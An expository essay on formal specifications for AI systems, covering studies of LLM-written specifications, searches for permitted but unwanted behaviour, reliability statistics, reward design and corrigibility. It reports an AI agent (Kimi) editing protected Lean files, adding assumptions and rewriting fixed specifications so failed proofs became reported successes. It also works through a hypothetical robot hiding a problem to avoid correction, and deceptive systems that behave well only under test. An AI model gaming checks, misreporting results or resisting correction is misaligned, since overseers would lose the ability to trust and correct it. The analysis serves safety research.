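Claude gained nothing by writing its own specification. The results hardly changed when Ma and colleagues also required the code to pass verification against Claude's specification, so proof was not the obstacle. A correct specification raised the average by ten points to 95.1 per cent, and only about three of those points came from knowing where to make the fix.

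Formal notation is not the only source of the gain. The agent that wrote the reference specifications had seen the tests and made each specification strict enough that code satisfying it should pass them. So where an issue was ambiguous, the reference would have resolved the ambiguity in line with the tests. Claude scored even higher on the tests, at 97.8 per cent, when it received a structured English specification instead.

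The formal version helped with behaviour that the tests didn't cover. Auditors searched for inputs on which Claude's fixes differed from the correct ones, and only 80.0 per cent of the fixes based on English specifications still counted as successes afterwards. With the formal references, 94.2 per cent passed both the tests and verification. Without any specification, the auditors' search cut the success rate from 85.0 to 58.2 per cent, so nearly a third of the fixes that had passed the tests were apparently wrong.

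Ma and colleagues also examined the specifications Claude wrote when it had only the issue and the existing code. Three AI auditors scored each one, and 56 per cent passed. The most common failure was in faithfulness, with 42.5 per cent of the specifications not covering all the behaviour the issue concerned. By comparison, 13.1 per cent ruled out correct behaviour, and 3.9 per cent were too weak on the functions they did cover.

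For the warehouse robot, a specification like this might describe the aisle perfectly but omit the loading bay. A reviewer checking each line would find nothing wrong. The results also fit the CLEVER audit, where Sosso and colleagues found that Claude made mostly errors in meaning, while the human authors made mostly errors in notation.

When Claude wrote a specification and a fix for the same issue, the specification failed the audit in 92 per cent of cases where the fix did not resolve the issue and 51 per cent of cases where it did. Even with an inadequate specification, Claude could still rely on the English description of the issue, much as IronFleet's programmers handled repeated requests that their specification never mentioned.

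AI models both wrote and audited the reference specifications, so a mistake shared by the writers and auditors could have passed every check. Ma and colleagues inspected some of the references by hand and found them correct, but say checking all of them this way isn't feasible. They describe the auditors' verdicts as evidence rather than proof.

Each reference had to agree with the human-written tests and fixes, which makes a shared misunderstanding less likely. An author specifying a new system lacks this protection, because the process starts from a known correct fix. The warehouse owners, for example, have no correct robot to compare their rules with.

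### Specifications for existing code

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, studied specifications that language models wrote for a verifier of programs that make complicated use of memory. They described the intended behaviour of each of 303 C functions in three ways: in English, as formal conditions, and as formal conditions with extra details that the proof needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o then had to supply whatever was missing, which produced 2,727 annotated functions.

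VeriFast accepted 31.4 per cent of the specifications. Fan and colleagues repaired a sample of the failures by hand and attributed 94 per cent of the errors to the models' poor knowledge of verifiers like VeriFast, such as not knowing where a condition belongs in the file. These models are more than a year old, but the result suggests that notation errors may persist in languages that few people use.

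The models did much better at preserving meaning. Their conditions were equivalent to the intended ones in 87 per cent of cases and stronger in another 5 per cent. They were weaker in 116 cases, 114 of which used English descriptions. Supplying the conditions formally nearly eliminated this error, but it requires someone to write the formal conditions first.

A condition can be inadequate even if a language model preserves it faithfully. For example, one function is supposed to add an item to the end of a list, but its stated condition requires only that it receive and return a list without loops. A function that returned the original list unchanged would satisfy this condition, which may be enough for someone who cares only about memory errors.

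All these functions had correct code. In practice, people often want a specification because they don't know whether the code is right, and a model that bases the specification on faulty code may describe the fault. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), using 500 correct and 903 incorrect solutions to programming-contest problems, all originally written by human programmers. They gave three models a problem statement and a solution, without revealing whether the solution was correct, and asked for a specification. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

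| Specification for an incorrect program | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the requirement and exposed the fault | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Rejected the program but misstated the requirement | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Followed the faulty program, which passed | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Was too weak, so the program passed | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclear | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Was not well formed | 176 | 413 | 390 |

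Models copied faulty behaviour into only 111 of the 1,730 well-formed specifications, or 6 per cent. For the simplest programs, which have no branches or loops, the rate was 17 per cent. Copying was the main reason incorrect programs passed, accounting for 111 of 185 cases.

The low overall rate offers limited reassurance, because verification seldom succeeded even for correct programs (277 of 1,500 attempts). If someone checked equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at these rates, about 27 per cent of those that passed would be incorrect, or about 13 per cent with GPT-5.5.

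Each model wrote a specification that matched the requirement for about a quarter of the incorrect programs. GPT-5.5 wrote many more well-formed specifications than the other two, but few of the extra ones counted as correct. This count may understate GPT-5.5's ability. The researchers classified specifications automatically by running test cases, and the results were unclear for 303 of GPT-5.5's, often because the specifications were complex. If all of those were correct, its success rate would be 60 per cent instead of 26. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning.

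Judging specifications by whether a proof succeeds can encourage models to copy the program into the specification. In one problem, a diamond starts as a single cell, and each larger diamond adds all the cells next to the previous one. A program correctly calculates the number of cells in the nth diamond as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied this expression into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When it was also given the problem statement, it wrote a definition that built up the diamond step by step. This was closer to the requirement, but the verifier couldn't prove that the program matched it. If the expression had been wrong, only the second specification could have exposed the error.

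Revising a specification after a failed proof carries a similar risk. When the models could revise their work using the verifier's output, the share of correct specifications for incorrect programs rose from 25 to 29 per cent overall. But GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and then got worse. The researchers suggest that further repairs may move a specification towards the faulty code. De Millo and colleagues warned of the same problem when engineers revise a specification to make a proof succeed.

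Formulas were a poor choice for judging whether a program was correct. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt, which works through a program in English, averaged 91 per cent accuracy across correct and incorrect programs. The best formal method with the same model averaged 31 per cent, partly because it got no credit for rejecting an incorrect program for the wrong reason.

One way to keep a model from copying the code into its specification is to hide the code from it. In *LM2Alloy* (2026), GPT-4o wrote a specification from the documentation of a program called Flipper, and tests based on that specification found a real bug that the existing tests had missed. But documentation leaves things out. For another program, Cerberus, a specification based on the code led to useful tests that the one based on the documentation did not.

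### Approving a formula that someone else wrote

People are also unreliable at the final step, checking the specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of rules written in a form of temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. The participants, some of whom knew formal methods, were right 45 per cent of the time on average. They tended to judge the rules valid, so they were more accurate on valid rules than on invalid ones.

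A person approving a model's draft faces much the same task as in the experiment, although the experiment did not compare human and machine authors. The tendency to approve could become harder to notice as models improve. If 95 per cent of drafts are right, someone who approves everything will be right 95 per cent of the time and catch no errors.

Experts do better but still miss errors. The experienced reviewer in Wang and colleagues' AUXSPEC project found 12 of the 14 known errors in machine-written specifications. Lahiri describes a GPT-4 specification that expert reviewers rated as "strong". The program was supposed to find the elements two lists have in common, and the specification required every element of the output to be in both lists, with no repeats. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. Automatic tests exposed the omission and several other mistakes that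 the human reviewers had missed.

Ambiguous English makes it harder to judge whether a formal specification matches its description, even for people who read the notation well. Fan and colleagues had at least two researchers independently compare each output's conditions with the original description. For the 909 outputs generated from English, the researchers disagreed more than 275 times before discussing their answers, and they attributed this to ambiguity in the English.

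Someone who can't read a formal specification may have little choice but to approve what a language model writes. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), students used ChatGPT while working with the verification language Dafny. Some trusted ChatGPT's suggestions because Dafny could check them. One student who was less comfortable with Dafny said, "I have to trust."

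The owners could approve examples instead. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. For a request to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

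The study was small and concerned programs, but people could use the same method to compare a model's drafts of a formula without reading them, just as the owners could with two authors' rules. However, users would be asked only about cases on which the drafts differ, so they could miss an omission that all the drafts share, even if different models wrote them.

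## Searching for behaviour that meets the specification and violates the intent

The owners of a system can look for omissions that all the drafts share by searching within a single specification for behaviour that it permits and they would reject. The search is a loop:

1. Generate a run that satisfies the formula.
2. Show it to someone who knows what the system is for.
3. If that person rejects the run, revise the formula to forbid it.
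4. Repeat until new runs stop turning up anything to reject.

Engineers already use a similar method called falsification, which looks for a run in which a system breaks its formula. Falsification takes the formula as given, so software can detect a violation by evaluating it. The loop tests the formula instead. It doesn't need a finished system, but it does need a person to judge the behaviour, because nobody has a formula for the intent. If a robot delivered every parcel nine years late, falsification against the original order rule would never find a violation, but the owners would reject the robot's behaviour as soon as they saw it.

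### Two rounds with the warehouse robot

Suppose the aisle has a gate at each end that the robot can open and close by radio, and the owners have added a deadline to the order rule:

G(person in aisle → robot not in aisle)

G(order → delivered within 30 minutes)

Without gates, the robot could be sure of keeping the aisle rule only by staying out. The gates give it another way. A tool that looks for a strategy guaranteed to satisfy both rules could return this one: shut the gates before anyone arrives in the morning, then deliver all day. Nobody is ever in the aisle, and every parcel arrives on time. The owners reject this because their staff need to stock the shelves, and they add a rule:

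G(person waiting outside gate → gate opens within 2 minutes)

In the second round, the tool returns a robot that opens the gate for half a second whenever someone is waiting, then shuts it before they can step through. This satisfies all three rules, but the owners reject it too and require the gate to stay open until the person has gone in or walked away.

Now no strategy is guaranteed to meet the specification, because a worker might stay in the aisle for an hour while an order waits. The original specification left out a requirement, and the repaired one is too strict. The owners could pause the 30-minute clock while someone is in the aisle, but then a third round of searching might find that a robot behind on its orders shuts a worker in to gain time.

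The owners can reject each of these runs at a glance, even though they might never have thought to write a rule about gates. This is the loop's main advantage over review, where people have to think of the missing rule themselves.

### Generating the behaviour

The owners can generate runs with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions. If they ask for any permitted run, it may return a dull one, such as a day with no orders. They can exclude runs they have already seen, or add a condition such as "someone waits outside the gate for an hour", but they can only write such a condition for a problem they already suspect.

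Mutation makes a small change to behaviour known to be correct, as Ma and colleagues did when they checked the SWE-Proof references. Property-based testing generates many random cases and checks a stated property on each. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two to test specifications of small programs. For each test case, an input and its expected output, the tool confirms that the specification allows the input and then runs the kind of check that Lahiri proposes.

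The tool searches for wrong outputs that the specification accepts by trying random outputs and small changes to the expected output. It flips "true" to "false", adds a little to a number, or deletes an item from a list. In one example, a program must decide whether a list can be sorted by rotating it, as 3, 4, 1, 2 can. A draft specification required only that the list have this property if the answer is "true". For the list 1, 2, 3, the expected answer is "true", but the tool found that the draft also accepts "false". A program that always answers "false" would therefore satisfy the draft. Requiring the answer to be "true" exactly when the list has the property fixes this.

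The test cases replace the person in the loop, because the tool treats any output except the expected one as wrong. This works only for tasks with a single right answer.

Feng and colleagues ran the checks on the reference specifications of two benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA, using the test cases supplied with them. Within a day, using one laptop, they found problems in 18 of CLEVER's 161 entries and 13 of VERINA's 189. Of the 18 CLEVER entries, 16 had specifications that were too weak, one had a possibly incorrect specification, and one had a bug in its reference program. Finding the 13 VERINA problems took nine minutes, while using an AI prover to compare specifications took about eight hours.

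### Why a later audit found more errors

The later audit by Sosso and colleagues judged 80 CLEVER specifications wrong, including 14 of the 18 entries the tests had flagged. The other four were the program bug, two tasks with more than one defensible reading, and task 96, where Claude had proved its own specification equivalent to the reference. GPT-5.4 also faulted the reference for task 96, so Claude may have repeated the reference's mistake.

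The audit found more errors mainly because it compared each reference with a second complete specification, which states what the author wanted for every input instead of the single input in a test case. If a formula goes wrong only when an input is zero, tests that never use zero won't reveal it. They can also miss an untried input on which no program can satisfy the specification. People reviewing a translation of CLEVER for *WybeCoder* (2026), a project on AI-written verified code, found and fixed specifications that no program could satisfy.

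The tests can also miss errors that look easy to find. The specification for task 72 accepts a program that always answers "false", and flipping the expected answer from "true" to "false" should expose this. But task 72 is not among the 18, perhaps because the tool could not evaluate its formula.

### Why optimisation makes rare gaps dangerous

Suppose that one in ten thousand of the plans that satisfy the robot's rules is bad. A robot that chooses a permitted plan at random will choose a bad one 0.01 per cent of the time. But suppose the robot compares n randomly generated plans and takes the one with the highest reward. If bad plans earn the most, as locking people out might for a robot rewarded per parcel, it will choose a bad plan whenever there is at least one among the n. If b is the share of permitted plans that are bad, the growth model's formula gives the probability of this:

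1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

| Plans compared | Chance of a bad choice if bad plans earn the most | Chance if bad plans earn no more than others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.01% |

The risk from a gap in a specification depends on how common bad plans are among the plans with the highest rewards, not among all permitted plans. Omitting a deadline from a delivery robot's specification may be harmless if faster deliveries receive more reward, because slow plans then never receive the highest reward.

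The owners can use the same effect before deployment. If they look at 50 permitted runs chosen at random, they have about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing a bad one. If a tool instead generates 100,000 permitted runs and shows them the one with the highest reward, that run will almost certainly be bad. They can also search for high-reward behaviour by training a trial robot in simulation and watching what it does.

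The deployed system may search more widely than the owners did. If one plan in a million is bad, a search through 10,000 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of including a bad one. A system that compares ten million plans will almost certainly find one.

AI agents can exploit gaps even when nobody asks them to. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi often edited parts of the Lean file it was supposed to leave alone. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote a fixed specification, and some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues had to add software to detect the changes and restore the original text.

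CLEVER's scoring rule also has a gap. It counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies one satisfies the other. If no program can satisfy either of two specifications, the rule therefore counts them as equivalent, even if they describe different tasks. Claude twice proved equivalence this way. Sosso and colleagues suggest closing the gap by comparing the specifications input by input, or by also requiring a program that satisfies each one.

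### AI provers and misstated mathematical problems

Some of the best-documented examples come from mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research conjectures. Google DeepMind's AI prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove the statements. When it succeeds, people check whether the statement means what its source intended, and most of these successes reveal a misstatement. The maintainers then correct the statement and the process repeats.

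They have corrected 291 statements using this and other methods. In 252 of them, the person formalising the problem made the mistake, for example by leaving out a condition or forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include zero. In the other 39, the original text left something unstated or was wrong.

Several of the statements come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed many problems that are still open. The record of AI work on four of them is mixed:

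| Erdős problem | What was wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 918 | A draft required an exact value where one early source allowed anything up to it | AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the draft |
| 124 | The formal statement included an unintended extra assumption | The AI prover Aristotle found a proof that did not use the assumption |
| 728 | The original wording was ambiguous | An AI result answered a stronger version that people took to be the intended question |
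| 978 | The original question lacked several conditions | Repeated attempts to formalise it led to a corrected question |

Only problem 918 is clearly a case of a prover solving the wrong problem. It concerns how many colours an infinite network needs if no two connected points may share a colour. In a 1968 paper, certain parts of the network had to need "at most" a particular infinite number of colours. A later paper by Erdős dropped the words "at most", and the draft statement required exactly that number. AlphaProof's trivial solution helped expose the discrepancy while the statement was still an internal draft.

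*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) notes that the AI result for problem 728 settles the stronger version and that the original remains ambiguous. Similarly, *h1* (2026), a paper on an AI prover, reports proofs of two conjectures from the list Written on the Wall II, obtained only after people had corrected the conjectures' formal statements.

A problem that asks for a value creates another kind of gap. Suppose someone asks a prover for the value of 1/2 × 2 but doesn't specify what type of number it should be. The prover can choose natural numbers, for which Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0, and correctly prove that the answer is 0. The collection's maintainers prevent this by specifying the answer's type in advance.

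Provers may also solve misstated problems more often than correct ones. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, suggests that misstated conjectures are probably easier to resolve. A small share of faulty statements could then account for a large share of the apparent successes.

As a rough illustration, suppose a collection has 1,000 open problems, of which 30 have formal statements that are too weak. This is the proportion found in an audit of 100 solved and supporting statements from *Formal Conjectures*, where 14 were unfaithful, including three that were too weak. Suppose also that a prover solves half of the weak problems and 3 per cent of the others, about the rate at which an early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It would solve 15 weak problems and 29 others, so about a third of its results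 would not settle the intended problem.

In practice, the effect can be much smaller. According to *OEIS Open*, people reviewed all 44 conjectures about integer sequences that a newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, had resolved, and found no misstatements. So provers don't always resolve faulty statements disproportionately often, at least when the statements are simple or someone has screened them well.

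### Limits of the search

Someone has to recognise a bad run, which may be harder than it was with the locked gates. If a simulation shows the owners only the robot and its delivery times, they won't see the staff queuing outside. A tool's warnings also need checking. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examined 469 cases in which AI-written specifications had not passed tests of their behaviour. In 357 cases the testing software had reported an error, and in the other 112 there was not enough evidence to confirm a fault in the specification.

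The search also covers only behaviour that is possible in the model. If the gates in the warehouse model are always open, no search will find a robot that shuts them. If the robot can shut them but people in the model never need the aisle, the search may produce a run in which the robot shuts the gates, without any sign that this causes a problem.

A search that finds nothing may have missed an error. Feng and colleagues also tested specifications that their own AI system had written for 188 of the VERINA tasks. Random testing caught only two of the seven faulty specifications that an AI judge had passed. Three of the other five wrongly restricted the output in certain cases, but the test cases happened to satisfy those restrictions.

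Random sampling can put a limit on how common bad runs are. If 10,000 permitted runs chosen at random are all acceptable, the owners can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.03 per cent of permitted runs are bad. But at that rate, an optimiser comparing 100,000 plans could still find about 30 bad ones, any of which it might choose. A targeted search gives no such limit, because its runs are not a random sample.

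Ruling out bad runs requires showing that the search covered every possibility. Feng and colleagues do this on a small scale when a formula means that some position in a list has a certain property. Their tool proves that the position is within the list, then checks every position. A solver can similarly cover every run of up to 100 steps in a model of the warehouse. But a person can't look at all those runs, so the owners would have to define a bad run as a formula, such as "someone waits outside the gate for more than ten minutes". If the solver found no such runs, that would rule out only the kinds of bad run the owners had thought to define.

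## Correcting specifications after deployment

Every search will miss some errors, and the owners of the warehouse robot could plan to fix those after they deploy it. Software companies have long done this, and Hoare gave the repair of errors found in use as one reason unproved software had become so reliable. If people can improve specifications in the same way, authors don't have to get them right the first time.

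The reply depends on four conditions:

- The error shows itself, and somebody recognises it as an error.
- People can reverse the harm, or live with it, until the correction arrives.
- The system accepts the new specification.
- The correction doesn't add an error as bad as the one it removes.

A delivery robot's missing deadline can be corrected after deployment because customers complain about late parcels, a refund settles the matter, the robot has no influence over which rules its owners load, and a deadline is a small addition that the owners can test. If a DNA synthesiser's forbidden list omits a pathogen, correcting it after deployment may be too late, because nobody may notice the omission until people fall ill, and correcting the list won't cure them.

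### Monitors, backups and approvals that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues propose watching a system while it runs for signs that its world model is wrong. Suppose a forklift crosses the aisle faster than the warehouse model says anyone can move. Correction could then go like this:

1. A monitor compares the observed speed with the model and detects the mismatch.
2. A simple backup controller takes over and stops the robot.
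3. Engineers correct the model or the rules and save the result as a new version, with a note of what changed and why.
4. A verifier checks the robot against the new version, because the old proof no longer applies.
5. The owners approve the robot for another fixed period.

The shields that Alshiekh's team built stop blocking actions once the environment departs from the model, so handing control to a backup is a clear improvement. But switching off the main controller is not always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving self-driving car, which the backup would have to bring to a safe state. They would give the backup its own smaller specification and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. As in the black-box simplex design, much then depends on a short set of emergency rules.

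Saving each version of the rules lets the owners find out which version the robot was following when someone got hurt, and return to an earlier one if a correction makes things worse.

Under a timed approval, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode when the period ends unless it passes verification again. A shorter period is easier to verify and leaves less time for the world model to go wrong. For the world model whose guarantee held with about 90 per cent probability over 1,000 steps, the probability over 100 steps is 99 per cent. However, ten 100-step approvals cover the same 1,000 steps, and 0.99¹⁰ is again about 90 per cent. Timed approvals therefore reduce the total risk only if people learn something during each period and act on it.

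Operators learn little about the specification by running the verifier again. A robot that speeds through the loading bay will pass verification at every renewal if no rule covers the bay, and the monitor won't stop it either. The missing information has to come from accident reports, complaints and people who work near the robot. An expiry date may be most useful as an occasion to collect this information.

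### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

If failures occur at a constant rate of 3/T per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is about 5 per cent. So after T hours without a failure, people can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/T.

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One system | 10,000 systems at once |
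|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 12 days |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

Engineers do set targets like the one in the last row. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for systems on civil aircraft. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

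Their calculation starts from complete ignorance about the failure rate. After T hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next T hours. Someone who wants even odds of another billion hours without a failure must therefore first observe a billion such hours. Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure.

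Fixing errors along the way doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent to below 0.1 per cent as testers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini report milder diminishing returns from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

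Testers tend to find the errors that cause frequent failures first, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini report that Adams (1984) studied some large software systems and found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In a program with 1,000 such faults, they would together cause a failure about every five years, and removing ten of them would lengthen that interval by less than three weeks.

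AI systems can build up running time much faster than aircraft, because a developer can run many copies. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. This speed is the best statistical argument for learning from deployment. But the copies would share a specification, so an event that triggers an error in one could trigger it in all of them on the same day.

The count also has to start again whenever somebody changes the specification, unless they can show that the earlier evidence still applies. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. They cite evidence from large systems that reliability eventually levels off, because a further fix is as likely to do harm as good. In a simple model, a specification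 starts with ten errors, and each repair removes one but adds 0.2 new ones on average. The owners will then need an average of 10/(1 − 0.2), or 12.5, repairs to clear them all. If each repair adds 0.5 errors they will need 20, and if each adds 1 they will never finish.

A clean record also covers only the failures that people recognise. If they recognise one in ten, the bound on the true rate rises from 3/T to 30/T. Looking back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulation can easily supply the hours. They add that confidence then depends on other things, such as whether the method of judging each test result is trustworthy. This is a serious obstacle for a specification, because if the simulator counts a run as a failure only when it breaks the formula, even three billion simulated hours provide no evidence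 about what the formula leaves out.

### Rewards designed by trial and error

Researchers already correct the objectives of learning agents repeatedly, although mostly before deployment. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and adjust the reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes asking researchers how they had designed the rewards in their published work on self-driving. The researchers explained their process for eight publications, and all eight had used some version of this method.

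Booth, Knox and colleagues found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that people who design rewards by trial and error can fit a reward to one learning algorithm. For example, warehouse owners might lower the reward for speed until their present robot stops cutting corners. With the same reward, a better algorithm could then find a shortcut that the old one missed. The earlier good behaviour would have come partly from the old algorithm's limits, so the owners would have to test the reward again with each new algorithm.

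*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which an AI model adjusts the reward. The model writes several rewards as computer code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful. Later rounds brought diminishing returns. According to the paper, this is probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly changed the weights. Changing the weights can't add a term that was left out of the sum.

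High scores also did not reliably indicate good behaviour. Nine of 67 agents trained to control a simulated humanoid earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward on tasks such as walking and crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers wrote programs that earned similar scores while hopping backwards or rocking in place, which showed that the fault lay partly in the benchmark. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

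Only two people rated the behaviour, and both were involved in the research, so their ratings are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But the force on the patient's arm doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, and their judgements of whether a care task had succeeded matched the benchmark only loosely. People can't see force in a video, so they would notice an error like this only if somebody had thought to measure the right quantity.

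Designers can also check a reward more directly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The measure could expose a bad reward before anyone trains on it, but it may mislead when people's stated preferences differ from what they really believe.

### Why a system might resist correction

Unlike a word processor, an AI system that plans ahead might have a reason to prevent its developers from correcting it, because it would evaluate the correction by its existing objective. Suppose a robot earns a point for each parcel and delivers 100 a day by keeping the aisle gates shut. If its owners learned about the gates, they would impose a rule that reduced deliveries to 80 a day. Over the next 30 days, the robot would earn 3,000 points if nothing changed and 2,400 under the new rule. Hiding the problem would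 therefore gain it 600 points, which gives it a reason to do so even without any desire to survive or hostility to its owners.

The incentive to resist correction is strongest for omissions, which are the errors that matter most. Repairing an omission forbids some behaviour that the old specification allowed, so the best score the system can reach stays the same or falls. Repairing an over-constraint allows more behaviour, so the best score stays the same or rises. A system that optimises its score would therefore favour corrections that loosen its rules and may resist those that tighten them.

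A system can resist correction only if it can predict the correction and influence whether it happens. A delivery robot whose rules sit in a separate shield it cannot edit may be able to do neither. But an AI agent that writes its own progress reports could leave out information that would prompt a correction. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two related risks: an agent trained on human feedback might seize control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. The 3/T bound would fail in the second case, because it assumes that the failure rate doesn't rise once people stop observing the system.

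Researchers call a system "corrigible", a term that Soares and colleagues used in 2015, if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. One approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the person and the AI as players in a game who receive the same reward, although only the person knows what earns it. The AI therefore learns something about its own goal when the person corrects it.

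Suppose a robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its owners would welcome a new route, worth 10 points, and a 20 per cent chance that the route would endanger staff, at a cost of 20. Taking the route without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the owners can stop the robot whenever the route is bad, it avoids the loss and its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so by its own calculation it does better to accept their control. The advantage shrinks if the robot thinks the owners make mistakes. If it expects them to be wrong a third of the time, whether the route is good or bad, accepting and refusing control are both worth 4. A robot that is certain the route is welcome gains nothing by letting anyone stop it.

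The system's author still has to specify how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and which goals they might have. If the author assigns zero probability to the possibility that speed in the loading bay is bad, the robot will interpret every attempt to slow it down there as a mistake by the owners. This error would be especially hard to fix after deployment, because the robot would misread the corrections needed to fix it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the method inherits many problems of inferring rewards from behaviour, including that most kinds of data, in any amount, fit more than one reward.

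### Starting with limited deployments

People who favor correcting specifications after deployment don't have to rely on the system's cooperation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that stops after a set time or on a remote command, as well as chips that work only in a permitted area. With a time limit, the system stops unless people renew its approval, so it can't keep running merely by delaying a review, though it still has an incentive to mislead the reviewers.

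Owners can also start where mistakes do little harm, with one robot in one aisle, and widen its permissions as its operating record grows. Littlewood and Strigini note that regulators could set less stringent requirements for the start of a system's life, which would openly make the decision one about acceptable risk. Starting small seems the most workable form of correction after deployment because it limits the harm while people are still finding the frequent errors.

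A system that has worked well under narrow permissions may still fail when its owners widen them. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody can use a program's record in one environment to predict its reliability in another, so a good year in the aisle is little evidence that the system will work in the loading bay. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. A small trial also won't reveal an error that does damage only when thousands of copies act together.

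Engineers can design systems so that a single mistake in one specification isn't enough to cause irreversible harm. British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers needed separate safety mechanisms to reach stricter targets. A DNA company could similarly hold each finished order for a week while a second laboratory screened it, leaving time to destroy a sequence that the first check wrongly approved. The delay works because everyone knows that shipping the DNA is the irreversible step. An AI agent that sends messages, changes software and spends money all day has no single step of this kind, so its owners would have to specify in advance which actions should wait.
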